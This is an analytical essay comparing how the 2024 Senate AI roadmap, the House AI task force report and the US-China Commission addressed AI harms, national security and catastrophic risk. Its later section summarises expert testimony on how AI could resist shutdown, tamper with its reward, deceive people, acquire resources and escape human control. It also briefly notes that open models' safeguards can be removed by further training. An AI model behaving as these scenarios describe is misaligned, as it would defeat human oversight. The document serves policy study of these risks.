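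The House task force's report had no chapter on children. The task force treated sexual deepfakes and AI fraud mostly as problems of content authenticity and recommended that Congress address demonstrable harms from synthetic content rather than speculative ones. It also suggested examining the laws that already apply, making sure victims have the tools they need, and working out the responsibilities of developers, content producers and distributors.

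Responsibility for this kind of harm is hard to divide. In the earlier example, the teenager who made a nude image of a classmate is plainly responsible, but the company whose app generated it could have refused the request, and the social network that spread it could have taken it down. The law might punish the boy, regulate the app, or give the network a deadline for removing the image. The task force identified these three parties but left Congress to decide what each should owe the girl.

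Restricting the law to demonstrable harm makes sense for synthetic media, because most of it is harmless and much of it is protected speech. In its statement on the House report, the American Civil Liberties Union called the task force "appropriately cautious" on deepfakes and welcomed its attention to real harms. But this caution hurts victims when a new kind of fake appears, because someone has to suffer the harm before anyone can demonstrate it.

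Fraud was the least developed of these topics in the roadmap. The senators only asked committees to find ways to deter it, named veterans as another vulnerable group, and suggested partnerships between government and companies. They did not ask for a new offence, which would do little to help catch scammers who may be calling from abroad, the harder problem with AI scams.

### Elections and copyright

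The Senate roadmap appeared less than six months before the November 2024 presidential election, too late for most new laws to affect it. The senators therefore addressed much of their election section to companies. They encouraged watermarking, which marks a file as AI-made in a way that software can detect, and "robust protections" against AI-generated content that is "objectively false". They also pointed states to existing federal guides for election officials and, in the innovation section, asked for money to help local election offices prepare for AI.

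"Objectively false" is a narrow standard, probably because the First Amendment protects much political speech. It would cover a fake recording of a candidate withdrawing from the race, but it would not clearly cover an AI-made image of a ruined city captioned "Your future if she wins", which is a prediction. The House task force did not give elections a separate chapter.

On copyright, writers and artists object both to companies training models on their work without asking or paying and to the finished models competing with them. The senators asked committees to examine federal policy on training data, including whether developers should have to disclose the copyrighted works they use. On the remaining issues, they asked committees to review reports from the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office. They were more specific about journalism, recognising publishers' concerns and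 noting that small towns and rural areas had already lost many of their local news outlets.

The task force devoted a chapter to intellectual property and recommended that Congress clarify the law, but neither group took a position on whether training on copyrighted work without permission is legal. A disclosure rule would still have some value while that question is open, because a novelist cannot sue or ask for a licence fee unless she can find out that a company used her books.

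### Mistakes in medicine, finance and government

For AI errors in particular industries, both groups relied heavily on the regulators already in place. Their main requests were as follows.

| Area | Senate roadmap | House report |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | Consider laws that support AI in medicine but protect patients, and that tell doctors and the public what data trained a medical model | Encourage practices that make medical AI safe, transparent and effective, and support standards for liability |
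| Finance | Look for gaps in financial regulation, and develop a law requiring accurate and representative data | Keep existing protections for consumers and investors, and help regulators gain expertise |
| Housing | Investigate the risks and benefits, with a focus on transparency and accountability | Keep existing protections |
| Government | Test AI systems before buying them, and explore ways to hear from affected members of the public | Tell people when AI plays a part in a government function, and adopt common standards |

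The senators called for "accurate and representative data" in both health care and finance, which shows that they took bias more seriously than the phrase "some have concerns" suggests. A program that learned to recognise skin cancer mostly from photographs of pale skin will probably do worse on dark skin. Requiring representative data is a direct way to reduce that kind of bias, and it is easier for both parties to support because it also improves the product. But data can represent the population well and still record past discrimination, as in the example of the hospital that predicts costs.

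The House asked agencies to tell people about AI's role in decisions. This disclosure addresses a problem that testing before purchase can't solve. A woman who loses her disability benefit can challenge the decision only if she has some idea of how the agency made it. If she learns that software was involved, she can ask what information it used and perhaps find that it confused her with someone else.

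In medicine, both groups had to weigh AI's errors against those doctors already make. The senators wanted the Food and Drug Administration to have tools to assess the benefits and risks of AI products. They also asked committees to examine how Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, pay for care that uses AI. Payment rules may affect patients as much as any safety rule, since hospitals have a strong reason to buy what insurers will pay for.

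### The Commission and American consumers

The Commission's AI chapter has no recommendation on discrimination, privacy, fraud or job losses in the United States, mostly because of the Commission's mandate. The commissioners did consider harm to American shoppers where China was involved. Another chapter of their annual report covers unsafe consumer goods from China, but it deals with enforcing import rules rather than with AI.

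In the AI chapter, the commissioners treated China's larger supply of public surveillance data as a possible advantage in training AI. A civil rights lawyer would see this surveillance as a harm to the people recorded.

### How critics and supporters responded

The Senate roadmap disappointed many advocacy groups. Within days, a coalition that included the AI Now Institute and Accountable Tech responded with a "shadow report", *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*. The report argued that industry had too much influence over the forums, and that the senators had offered public money for AI instead of enforceable rules against the harms it was already causing.

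The text of the roadmap supports much of this criticism. The senators named a sum for innovation but asked for no comparable sum for enforcing civil rights or consumer law. The forum lists offer more mixed evidence on influence. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a civil rights coalition, joined the chief executives at the first forum. Critics of the industry were able to speak, but the roadmap gave them little they could enforce.

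The senators' principle that existing law applies to AI is a partial answer, since a lender whose software discriminates already breaks the law. The argument is strongest where victims can tell that something went wrong and weaker for opaque systems. The senators acknowledged this when they asked for regulators to have better access to information.

Civil rights groups received the House report more warmly. In The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *House Bipartisan AI Task Force Report Recognizes Need for AI Safeguards* (2024), Wiley said that faulty AI systems "inexplicably deny life-saving health care", turn down deserving families for mortgages and jail innocent people. She credited the task force with recognising the need for guardrails. The ACLU commended it for acknowledging that AI was harming people "right now" through discrimination and surveillance, but wanted more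 concrete action and wanted states to remain free to pass stronger protections.

Some of this praise came from people who had taken part in the work. Damon Hewitt, the head of the Lawyers' Committee, had spoken on a task force panel and attended the Senate forum on elections. Two Democratic members of the task force also singled out the civil rights findings for praise. Don Beyer said he was "proud to see" them, as quoted in Barnabi's *House Task Force on AI releases 273-page report of policy recommendations*, and Yvette Clarke expressed satisfaction with them in an article by Ashlee Banks for the *Afro* newspaper. Because the two members helped write the report, their approval is weak evidence of its quality, but it suggests that the Democrats had made this chapter a priority in the negotiations.

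The Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024) praised both groups of legislators for "sending the right signals" about research. The association's members include university departments and company laboratories, which stood to gain from the research funding. Companies also had reason to be pleased that neither group had proposed a general licence for AI products or a new AI regulator.

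### What became law

Congress soon passed a federal law against non-consensual intimate images, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Hill reported in December 2024 that Jeffries hoped to see AI bills in the continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps the government funded. The first version included the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but the deal collapsed and Congress passed a shorter resolution without it. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in February 2025, the House followed in April by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

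The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether real photographs or "digital forgeries" made with AI. It also requires online platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a process for these requests, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this part of the law.

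In the case of the fake nude, the law therefore places duties on the boy who publishes the image and on the social network, but not on the company that made the app. The near-unanimous votes are understandable because the victim is identifiable, the harm is plain and almost nobody defends the conduct. Free-speech groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation still objected to the removal rule because they feared that platforms would delete lawful images rather than risk missing the deadline.

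Congress made slower progress on the other harms. By the end of 2025, it had not passed the comprehensive privacy law that the senators supported or the Kids Online Safety Act, which would make platforms take reasonable care to protect children. The Senate had approved that act by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024. Bills to protect people's voices and likenesses from AI copies had not become law either.

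This left most victims dependent on existing law, whose protection depends on who enforces it. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. A federal regulator following that order would have little reason to investigate a hiring program that passes two women for every three men, unless it suspected intentional discrimination.

State governments can fill some of these gaps, as the ACLU had hoped. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

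## What did each document count as a national security threat?

The national security passages in the three documents describe three dangers. A rival country may use AI, for example to steer drones or forge propaganda. An AI model may help a government or a private person build a weapon that could kill thousands. The American armed forces may adopt AI too slowly and fall behind a faster enemy.

The senators dealt with all of these dangers. The House task force devoted its national security chapter mostly to the slow adoption of AI and discussed weapons of mass destruction in a chapter on open models. The commissioners concentrated on what China could do with AI and other technologies, and on keeping American technology from the Chinese military. The remedies differ and sometimes conflict. Buying AI faster for the military does nothing to stop a terrorist from misusing a chatbot, and it may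 mean skipping tests that would have found a fault.

### Help with biological and chemical weapons

Someone who wants to spread a deadly disease needs a pathogen, equipment, and the skill to use both. A chatbot may supply some of that skill, though not the equipment. For example, a model that can explain why an experiment failed might replace a trained colleague, who would probably have asked about the experiment's purpose.

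Specialised programs can also be misused. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had made a small change to a drug-discovery program so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. Making a molecule is much harder than proposing one.

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group responded mostly by requesting funding. Its list of defence priorities for emergency funding included work by the Defense, Homeland Security and Energy departments to assess and reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI makes worse. The group also wanted to support progress in "AI-augmented chemical and biological synthesis", along with safeguards against dangerous materials and pathogens. Funding both is reasonable if the same tools can produce medicines and poisons. One possible safeguard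 is for companies that make DNA to order to screen orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens.

The senators referred committees to two national commissions, on AI and on emerging biotechnology, for further advice on bioweapons. The biotechnology commission did not publish its final report until April 2025, so some of that advice was not yet available. The senators' only stated aim was to stop "adversaries from procuring necessary capabilities" for an AI-enhanced bioweapons programme. That wording suggests a government with laboratories and a budget. A lone attacker with a chatbot and ordinary equipment might procure very little, so purchase controls would be less useful against him.

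### The House task force and open models

The House task force raised the topic of chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in its chapter on open and closed systems, which begins about 100 pages after the national security chapter ends.

There is a good technical reason for this placement. A company with a closed model runs it on computers it controls, so it can refuse a request for help with a nerve agent, close the customer's account, and fix a safeguard that someone has bypassed. With an open model, anyone can download the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, then run it privately, remove its safeguards with some further training, and keep the copy even if the company withdraws the original.

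But the placement also made weapons part of an argument about openness. According to Kudrin and colleagues, the task force listed misuse by malicious actors, faster AI development by adversaries, and more AI-generated images of child sexual abuse as risks, and set them against the benefits of openness for research and innovation. A reader who wanted to know how dangerous the best closed models might be would not think to look there, although closed models can also help attackers who use deceptive prompts to get answers or steal the models' weights.

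The task force found only limited evidence for restricting open models, though it left room for restrictions later. The Commerce Department had reached a similar view in July 2024, when it advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights rather than restrict them. An experiment published in January 2024 by RAND, a research organisation, gave some support to both conclusions. Teams used the internet to plan a biological attack, and some also had a language model. Experts did not find the plans made with a model significantly more workable.

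The task force's finding of limited evidence applies to the models of 2024 and is a poor guide to later ones. The evidence was limited partly because tests had found little danger and partly because few people had run good tests. The studies were small, and no ethical experiment could go as far as making a real weapon. Models then improved, and in mid-2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each put stronger safeguards on a new model because they could not rule out that it would help people with little training make biological weapons.

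Waiting for more evidence is also riskier with open models. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can still withdraw it, but no law can recall every downloaded copy of an open model's weights. However, restricting open models would immediately burden university researchers and small companies that rely on them, and some might switch to Chinese open models.

### Who tests models for these dangers?

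Only the government can produce some of the evidence needed to assess AI risks. For example, a company can't easily check whether its model has described a nuclear warhead correctly, because the correct answer is secret. The senators asked for funding for testbeds and evaluation tools at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. They also supported funding for the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a new testing body within the Commerce Department.

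The Senate's AI roadmap pays less attention to hacking. Its one request on cyber operations is for legislation "bolstering the use of AI in U.S. cyber capabilities", although a model that finds software flaws for an American agency could also find them for a criminal.

Federal testing soon covered both CBRN and cyber dangers. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before release, and in November the institute formed a group with other agencies to test for these and other dangers. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The commerce secretary told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration on software that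 separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors.

The centre also began to compare American models with Chinese ones, much as the commissioners had. In September 2025 it published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and judged the models less capable than leading American ones and easier for attackers to hijack.

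Companies took part in this testing under voluntary agreements. That September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to an Energy Department testing programme before release. The Senate roadmap had left committees to work out when such a requirement would be justified. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025.

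### Could a model be a state secret?

The senators asked committees to work out when an AI system would pose "such a grave risk to national security" in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. As an example, they cited how the Energy Department treats Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear secrets.

Most government secrets are secret because an official decided to classify them. Under the president's rules on classification, an official can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Those rules would not normally cover a model that a private company trained with its own money.

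Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Restricted Data instead includes all information about the design of atomic weapons, the production of the special nuclear material used in them, and the use of that material to generate energy, regardless of its source, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because even a physicist who worked out a bomb design on her own, without seeing any secret information, would have created Restricted Data.

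The government tried to enforce this rule in 1979, when it learned that the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had used public sources and interviews. A judge blocked the article for about six months, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. No higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

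A similar law for AI would let the government make a company's model secret even if no official had helped to build it. The company might need cleared staff and guarded buildings, and it could not publish the weights. Keeping only the weights secret would be a smaller change than it sounds, because the leading developers of closed models already guard them as trade secrets. Making the whole product secret would be drastic, since the company could no longer sell it to the public. The senators did not say whether the law would cover the weights, the training methods or the model's answers.

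The comparison is weakest on timing. An expert can tell that a document describes a bomb by reading it, but testers have to discover what a model can do, and hundreds of employees might have used it by then. If the company had already released the weights, classification would come too late.

A narrower proposal in the same section is about protecting existing secrets. The senators encouraged intelligence, defence and energy officials to work with developers to keep models from "inadvertently leaking or reconstructing" classified information. A model can leak a secret only if the secret was in the training data or in something a user typed. Reconstruction is harder to prevent, because filtering secrets out of the training data would not stop it. For example, a model might combine a warship's supply contracts, port records and satellite photographs, all public, and correctly work out where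 the ship is going.

### Slow adoption and autonomous weapons

The House task force's national security chapter runs to about 15 pages and mainly covers how the Defense Department can use AI well. According to Kudrin and colleagues, the task force reviewed the department's experiments in logistics, operations and autonomous vehicles, and recommended more AI training for its workforce. It also emphasised that the armed forces must be able to use AI in "contested" and "denied" environments, where an enemy interferes with their operations or shuts them out. For example, a drone that sends its video to a distant data centre for analysis is of little use once an enemy jams the link, so its AI model has to be small enough to run on the drone itself.

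The task force argued for urgency largely because of China. It said the Chinese Communist Party's lower standards for using AI as a weapon raised "grave concerns". This is a good reason to prepare defences, but it could also tempt American officials to keep up by lowering their own standards, and receiving a new system early doesn't help a commander if it misidentifies targets.

The task force also reported that China led the United States in AI patent applications, journal publications and journal citations. A month earlier, the commissioners had reported that American papers led in citations. The two counts may have included different publications, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

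The senators were also worried about slow adoption. Of the 12 items in their list of defence funding priorities, nine would help the Defense Department develop, buy or use AI, for example to predict when weapons need maintenance. Two others would help the government assess dangers from AI, and the last is the mixed request on chemical and biological synthesis. In the national security section, the senators also asked for faster security clearances for AI specialists. They wanted to address AI's rising demand for electricity partly so that the United States could stay competitive with China.

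Speed and caution conflict most sharply over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The Defense Department's policy, revised in January 2023, does not ban them but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must also review some of the weapons. The senators recognised the department's transparency about this policy and asked committees to assess whether to put parts of it into law or to require notifications when the department develops or deploys such weapons. A law would last longer because the department could not change it on its own.

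The Washington Times (2024) reported that the House task force recommended "robust oversight" of the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons and urged the House Armed Services Committee to lead in holding hearings. Both groups thus treated these weapons as something for Congress to supervise, and neither proposed a ban. The annual defence act, which became law within a week of the House report, requires the Pentagon to report to Congress on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

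### China's armed forces and Chinese companies

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission discussed autonomous weapons mainly as something China was building. It listed autonomous unmanned systems, data processing, decision-making and "cognitive warfare" among the military uses of AI that China was developing. Cognitive warfare means trying to influence what an opponent's soldiers, leaders and public think.

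An expert from CNAS (2024), a Washington defence policy think tank, had told the Commission that these uses fit into a plan by China's leader, Xi Jinping, to modernise the armed forces in three stages. "Mechanization" gives them modern equipment, "informatization" links it to networks such as GPS, and "intelligentization" adds AI, quantum computing and big data. Xi aims to "basically complete" modernisation by 2035 and to have a "world-class" military by mid-century.

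The Department of Defense's later report, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), similarly said that China was still accelerating its development of military AI. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the report said China had invested during 2024 in AI for unmanned systems, intelligence collection and analysis, decision support, cyber operations, and information campaigns. Both lists are better evidence of China's effort than of its results, and neither establishes that China has a system that would work in a war.

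Apart from the AGI programme, most of the recommendations in the Commission's technology chapter are about other technologies, and AI comes in only indirectly.

| Technology | What the commissioners wanted | The danger they had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology | Government approval before Chinese entities become involved in biotechnology companies operating in the United States | Chinese firms gain access to key technologies and data |
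| Energy equipment | Limits or a ban on Chinese-controlled grid batteries, transformers and similar products that involve remote servicing or monitoring | Threats to the electricity supply and other critical infrastructure |
| Other connected devices | Wider use of the planned rules on internet-connected vehicles, to cover industrial machinery and appliances | Someone in China reaches the device remotely or through an update |
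| Technology start-ups | No board seats or information rights for China-based investors in strategic sectors | Investors pass on sensitive plans |
| Quantum technology | Federal investment at every stage, from basic research to sale | China gains a military or commercial lead |

A manufacturer that can service energy equipment such as batteries remotely may also be able to switch it off. The biotechnology proposal is about data and market position. Although the chapter covers both AI and biotechnology, none of its recommendations mentions that AI could help someone design a pathogen.

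The commissioners were firmest about start-ups, asking Congress to "enact legislation" against board seats. MeriTalk softened this to "considering legislation" in its summary.

### Chips and export controls

Export controls are the main American tool for keeping advanced AI from rivals. A company must get a licence, usually from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, before it exports certain goods. Since October 2022, the controls have restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chips are easier to control than software because they are physical objects with few suppliers. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission noted that Nvidia and AMD dominate the design of advanced chips and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of them.

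The senators wanted the bureau to have more staff and better software. They also asked committees to investigate whether it needed new powers and whether it was feasible to build security mechanisms into chips. Such a mechanism might report a chip's approximate location, so an inspector could learn that a chip sold to a company in Singapore had ended up in Shenzhen. Finally, they asked committees for a framework to decide "when, or if" export controls should apply to powerful AI systems as well as chips.

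The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission went into more detail in one of its ten key recommendations. It asked Congress to fund more experts and enforcement agents at the bureau, and to have the president set up a task force to assess whether the controls were working. It also wanted the bureau to inform Congress within 30 days of approving a sale to anyone on the Entity List, the government's register of foreign organisations subject to special licensing.

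The commissioners' own evidence on the controls is mixed. They wrote that the controls had reduced China's access to high-end chips but, together with Beijing's ambitions, had also pushed Chinese chipmakers to develop faster. State-led investment in China's chip industry had passed $150 billion since 2014, and a government-backed fund raised another $47.5 billion in May 2024. Huawei claimed its Ascend 910B chip reached up to 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, in training large language models. Some experts thought a large share of Huawei's chips came out faulty, which would raise the cost of each working one. Nvidia also has an advantage in CUDA, the software programmers use to build AI applications on its chips, so a competitor needs more than an equally fast chip. Because China was investing heavily long before 2022, it is hard to tell how much of its later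 progress the controls caused.

In January 2025 the Biden administration briefly settled the senators' question about AI systems. A new rule extended chip licensing to much of the world and, for the first time, controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted open models. In May, two days before companies had to comply with most of its requirements, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

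The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted tighter enforcement of export controls and sanctions because of China's "systematic and persistent evasion" of them. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) asks Congress to consider combining the export control bureau, the Treasury's sanctions office and part of the State Department into one body.

President Trump instead loosened the chip controls. In December 2025 he said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips and software. Opponents reply that the chips add to the computing power available to China's armed forces. The disagreement is partly about timing. The extra computing power arrives immediately, while any benefit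 from dependence lasts only until Chinese companies can make comparable chips.

Members of both parties in Congress tried to set firmer limits. The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would require advanced chips to have location verification before they are exported. Nvidia has objected to building tracking or shut-off controls into its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, but negotiators left this out of the final act in December 2025.

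In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by a wide margin. The bill would let the Commerce Department require a licence when foreign customers use controlled chips over the internet, which would address the cloud rentals that the commissioners warned about in 2024.

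## How did the Senate and House treat AGI and catastrophic risk?

Most of the dangers in the national security passages involve an enemy, such as a foreign army or a terrorist. AI might also cause a catastrophe without an enemy, if people lost control of a system that nobody had built as a weapon. The senators hinted at this risk in their introduction, but they asked committees only to study it. The House task force's report has no chapter on it.

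### What became of the "doomsday scenarios"?

In the roadmap's introduction, the Senate AI Working Group named four risks that had brought its members together: changes to the workforce, doubts about how existing laws apply to AI, shifts in national security, and "the threat of potential doomsday scenarios". The roadmap gave the workforce and national security each a heading and a list of requests. The doubts about existing laws led to a request that committees find and fill legal gaps, and another about who should be liable when AI harms a consumer.

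The senators gave the doomsday scenarios no heading and did not mention them in any recommendation. The phrase appears again only in an appendix, in their summary of the December 2023 forum on AI risks. That summary is also the only place they mention "catastrophic and existential risks".

The senators may have addressed the danger without using dramatic words, so their requests are better evidence than their vocabulary. Three requests could apply to a catastrophe. The senators wanted the capabilities-based regime to take long-term risks into account, and they wanted committees to consider expert advice on bioweapons and to study AGI. They did not mention loss of control in any of these requests.

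The witnesses wrote their statements for a forum on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", but the senators also changed that title, to "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", in their roadmap. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. The senators did not use the word anywhere in the roadmap, even in their request for research on AI risks.

Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, had been more direct. He told the forum it would discuss the long-term risks of AI, and he asked whether AI could help someone create a deadly new pathogen or surpass the smartest humans. He also raised the problem of AI systems interacting with each other under less and less supervision. But he asked what guardrails, "if any", Congress should set. He wanted witnesses to drop the usual comparisons to electricity and nuclear power, because he considered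 AI less innocuous than electricity and, in most of its uses, less dangerous than nuclear power.

Schumer planned an hour on the risks and an hour on solutions. The commentary *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)* complains that existential risk got at most part of the last two forums, while everyday benefits and everyday harms each got three full forums.

### How the witnesses thought people could lose control

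The written statements of the forum's seventeen participants explain what the roadmap leaves vague. Yoshua Bengio gave the most detailed account of how people might lose control of AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the methods behind modern AI.

*Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) described several ways an AI system could come to have a reason to avoid being switched off. Someone might deliberately order a powerful system to preserve itself above all else. A well-intentioned developer might fail to give a system the right goals, because nobody knows how to do that reliably. Developers also train models partly by rewarding good behaviour, and a capable system might pursue the reward itself by taking control of whatever supplies it, much as a dog trained with biscuits may learn to open the tin. In each case, being switched off would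 prevent the system from reaching its goal.

People might also give up control gradually. If a bank's rivals let AI make lending decisions in seconds, the bank may feel it has to do the same, and it would lose that speed if it checked each decision. Bengio warned that organisations could hand over more and more important decisions in this way. This structural risk could arise even if every system did what its makers intended.

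The computer scientist Stuart Russell focused on badly chosen objectives. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, described the King Midas problem, in which a system pursues exactly what people asked for, and they find that they asked for the wrong thing. He gave the example of existing social media software that learned to manipulate people because its designers had told it to maximise clicks. A more intelligent system might also acquire resources, deceive people and prevent them from interfering. It could act without a robot body by using email and payments to hire people.

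Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the safety of smarter-than-human AI, predicted that people would lose control of such AI if developers built it with anything like the understanding they had in 2023. In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) wrote that the most likely outcome would then be human extinction. He pointed out that humans had wiped out many other species without hating them, because human goals conflicted with theirs.

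The comparison explains how an AI system could be dangerous without being hostile. It is weaker evidence that disaster is likely, because the other species did not design or train humans. Bourgon replied, in effect, that developers don't really design modern AI either, since they "grow" it from data and can't explain the result. But he did not think the systems of 2023 threatened humanity's existence.

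Two AI companies took a middle position. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023), a co-founder of Anthropic writing on its behalf, said that a model might cause large-scale devastation through misuse or by acting against its designers' intentions. He did not consider the systems of 2023 an imminent concern and allowed that making AI safe might turn out to be easy. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, Mądry (2023) told the senators that OpenAI had a team working on catastrophic risk.

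### The sceptics, and what the senators kept

Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz thought fear of AI catastrophe was the main danger. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, he argued that people who predicted the end of humanity offered little or no data, and that rules based on their predictions would help large companies shut out smaller ones, restrict open models and weaken the United States against China (Casado, 2023). The computer scientist Andrew Ng also doubted the predictions, calling fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng, 2023). Omaar, in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, argued from history that new technologies often lead people to claim that humanity has acquired a power it cannot control.

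Casado's point about large companies deserves attention because a licence that costs millions of dollars would hurt a start-up more than it would hurt Google. But he was wrong that the industry had "solved" the black-box problem. Kaplan, whose company was working on that problem and had an incentive to advertise progress, still called it very difficult.

Janet Haven, who directs the research institute Data & Society, disagreed with both camps about where Congress should start. She told the senators that the best way to address theoretical future risks was to deal with the harms AI was already doing to Americans (Data & Society, 2023). This works when the same remedy addresses both. An agency that learns to investigate faulty hiring software can use its staff and legal powers on other systems, but its auditors would have no reason to check whether a model can copy itself to another computer.

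Schumer told reporters that the panellists had been calmer than many AI experts, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*. Some of the panellists' written requests were still drastic. The table compares a selection of them with the senators' closest requests.

| What a witness wanted | Who wanted it | The senators' nearest request |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must show that a powerful system is safe before release | Bengio, Russell | A framework for deciding when to require tests before release |
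| Government permission to develop the most advanced systems | Bengio, Bourgon | None |
| An off-switch that a regulator can use | Bengio, Russell (for open models) | None |
| Urgent research on alignment | Bengio | A law to support research on risks from AI capabilities |
| More money to enforce export controls on chips | Bourgon | More money for staff and software at the export control bureau |
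| A coalition of countries that agree not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree it is safe | Bourgon | Powers for agencies to work on AI agreements with allies |
| No prohibition of open models | Casado | An investigation of open and closed models |

The senators and Bourgon both wanted export controls, the senators to keep powerful chips from rivals and Bourgon to make it almost impossible to train a smarter-than-human system outside the coalition. The limits Bourgon proposed would also have applied to the American military.

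The Senate AI Working Group's summary gives little idea of how far apart the witnesses were on regulation. The group reported that participants "varied substantially" in how worried they were but agreed on more research, including standard baselines for assessing risk. Bengio and Casado could both accept more research, but Bengio also wanted the government to be able to stop a company from training a model. In their roadmap, the senators mostly requested more analysis of AGI.

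### The AGI paragraph

The Senate AI Working Group recognised "uncertainty and unknowns" about whether general-purpose systems would achieve AGI, and noted that experts had not agreed on a definition or threshold for it. The senators asked committees to define AGI better with the help of experts, describe how likely its development is and how large its risks would be, and develop a policy framework "based on that analysis".

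Engineers and insurers assess risk by combining the chance of an accident with the damage it would do. For AGI, the chance is the hardest part to estimate. If a disaster would kill 300 million people, the expected loss is 300,000 lives at a probability of one in 1,000 and 30 million at one in ten. Committees that heard from Ng and Bourgon would get estimates at least that far apart, and would have no record of past AGI systems to check them against.

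Russell defined AGI as a machine that matches or exceeds humans "in every relevant dimension". Bengio required only a general and autonomous system that equals people in most or all knowledge work. A program that could do the work of an accountant and a lawyer, but could not guide a robot through a kitchen, might meet Bengio's definition but not Russell's, so a committee using Bengio's would probably expect AGI sooner. Bengio reported that he and two other leading researchers expected AGI in a few years to a few decades.

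Congress could also write rules for dangerous systems without defining AGI. Russell suggested "red lines", behaviours so plainly unacceptable that any system showing them would have to come off the market. His examples included systems copying themselves and breaking into other computers. A tester can check for either without deciding whether the system is generally intelligent. These red lines would fit well in a capabilities-based regime, but the senators put that regime under "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" and AGI under "National Security", and did not connect the two.

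In the AGI paragraph, which comes just before a request about space debris, the senators asked about the risks of "AGI development" without saying whose. Their request would therefore include the risk of an American company building a system it could not control. Readers could easily take AGI for a weapon that China might get first, because the paragraph follows a request that intelligence agencies keep monitoring AI, including AGI, that adversaries develop.

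Placing the paragraph there probably made defence and intelligence committees more likely to treat the risk as their responsibility. Those committees have access to classified information and experience with unlikely but terrible events, such as nuclear war. They have less experience regulating software companies, which would be needed if the danger came from a commercial product. The senators did not name a committee or set a deadline, so nobody in particular was responsible for starting.

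### Demonstrable harm in the House report

None of the House report's 15 chapters is about AGI, loss of control or catastrophic risk in general. Readers have to infer the task force's approach to such dangers from what it wrote about uncertain harms in narrower fields.

The House report's best-known phrase on the subject, that Congress should address "demonstrable harms, not speculative harms", comes from the chapter on content authenticity and is about synthetic content, not AI as a whole. Protecting free speech is a good reason for caution about laws on fake images, but a much weaker one for caution about requiring companies to test whether their models can help someone make a pathogen.

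In its chapter on open models, the task force advised Congress to focus on demonstrable harms and physical threats. Including threats is important because it lets Congress consider AI-assisted attacks before one has killed anyone. CBRN weapons are among the clearest physical threats. Loss of control fits this focus less well, because a system that manipulated financial markets or government officials might do enormous damage without looking like a physical threat at first.

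A harm can also be demonstrable before it has occurred. On this reading, better tests turn speculative harms into demonstrable ones. An engineer can demonstrate that a bridge will fail in a high wind by testing a scale model, even though the bridge is still standing. Similarly, testers might show that an AI system can break into a power company's network by letting it attack a copy of that network.

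The House task force discussed the evaluation of AI systems in its chapter on research and standards, which makes the chapter more relevant to catastrophic risk than its title suggests. If Congress will act only on evidence, the quality of the tests largely determines when it acts. But research on testing does not oblige a company to use the tests or publish a worrying result. The task force could have explicitly connected testing to regulation by saying what result would justify restricting the most capable models.

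### Can Congress wait for evidence?

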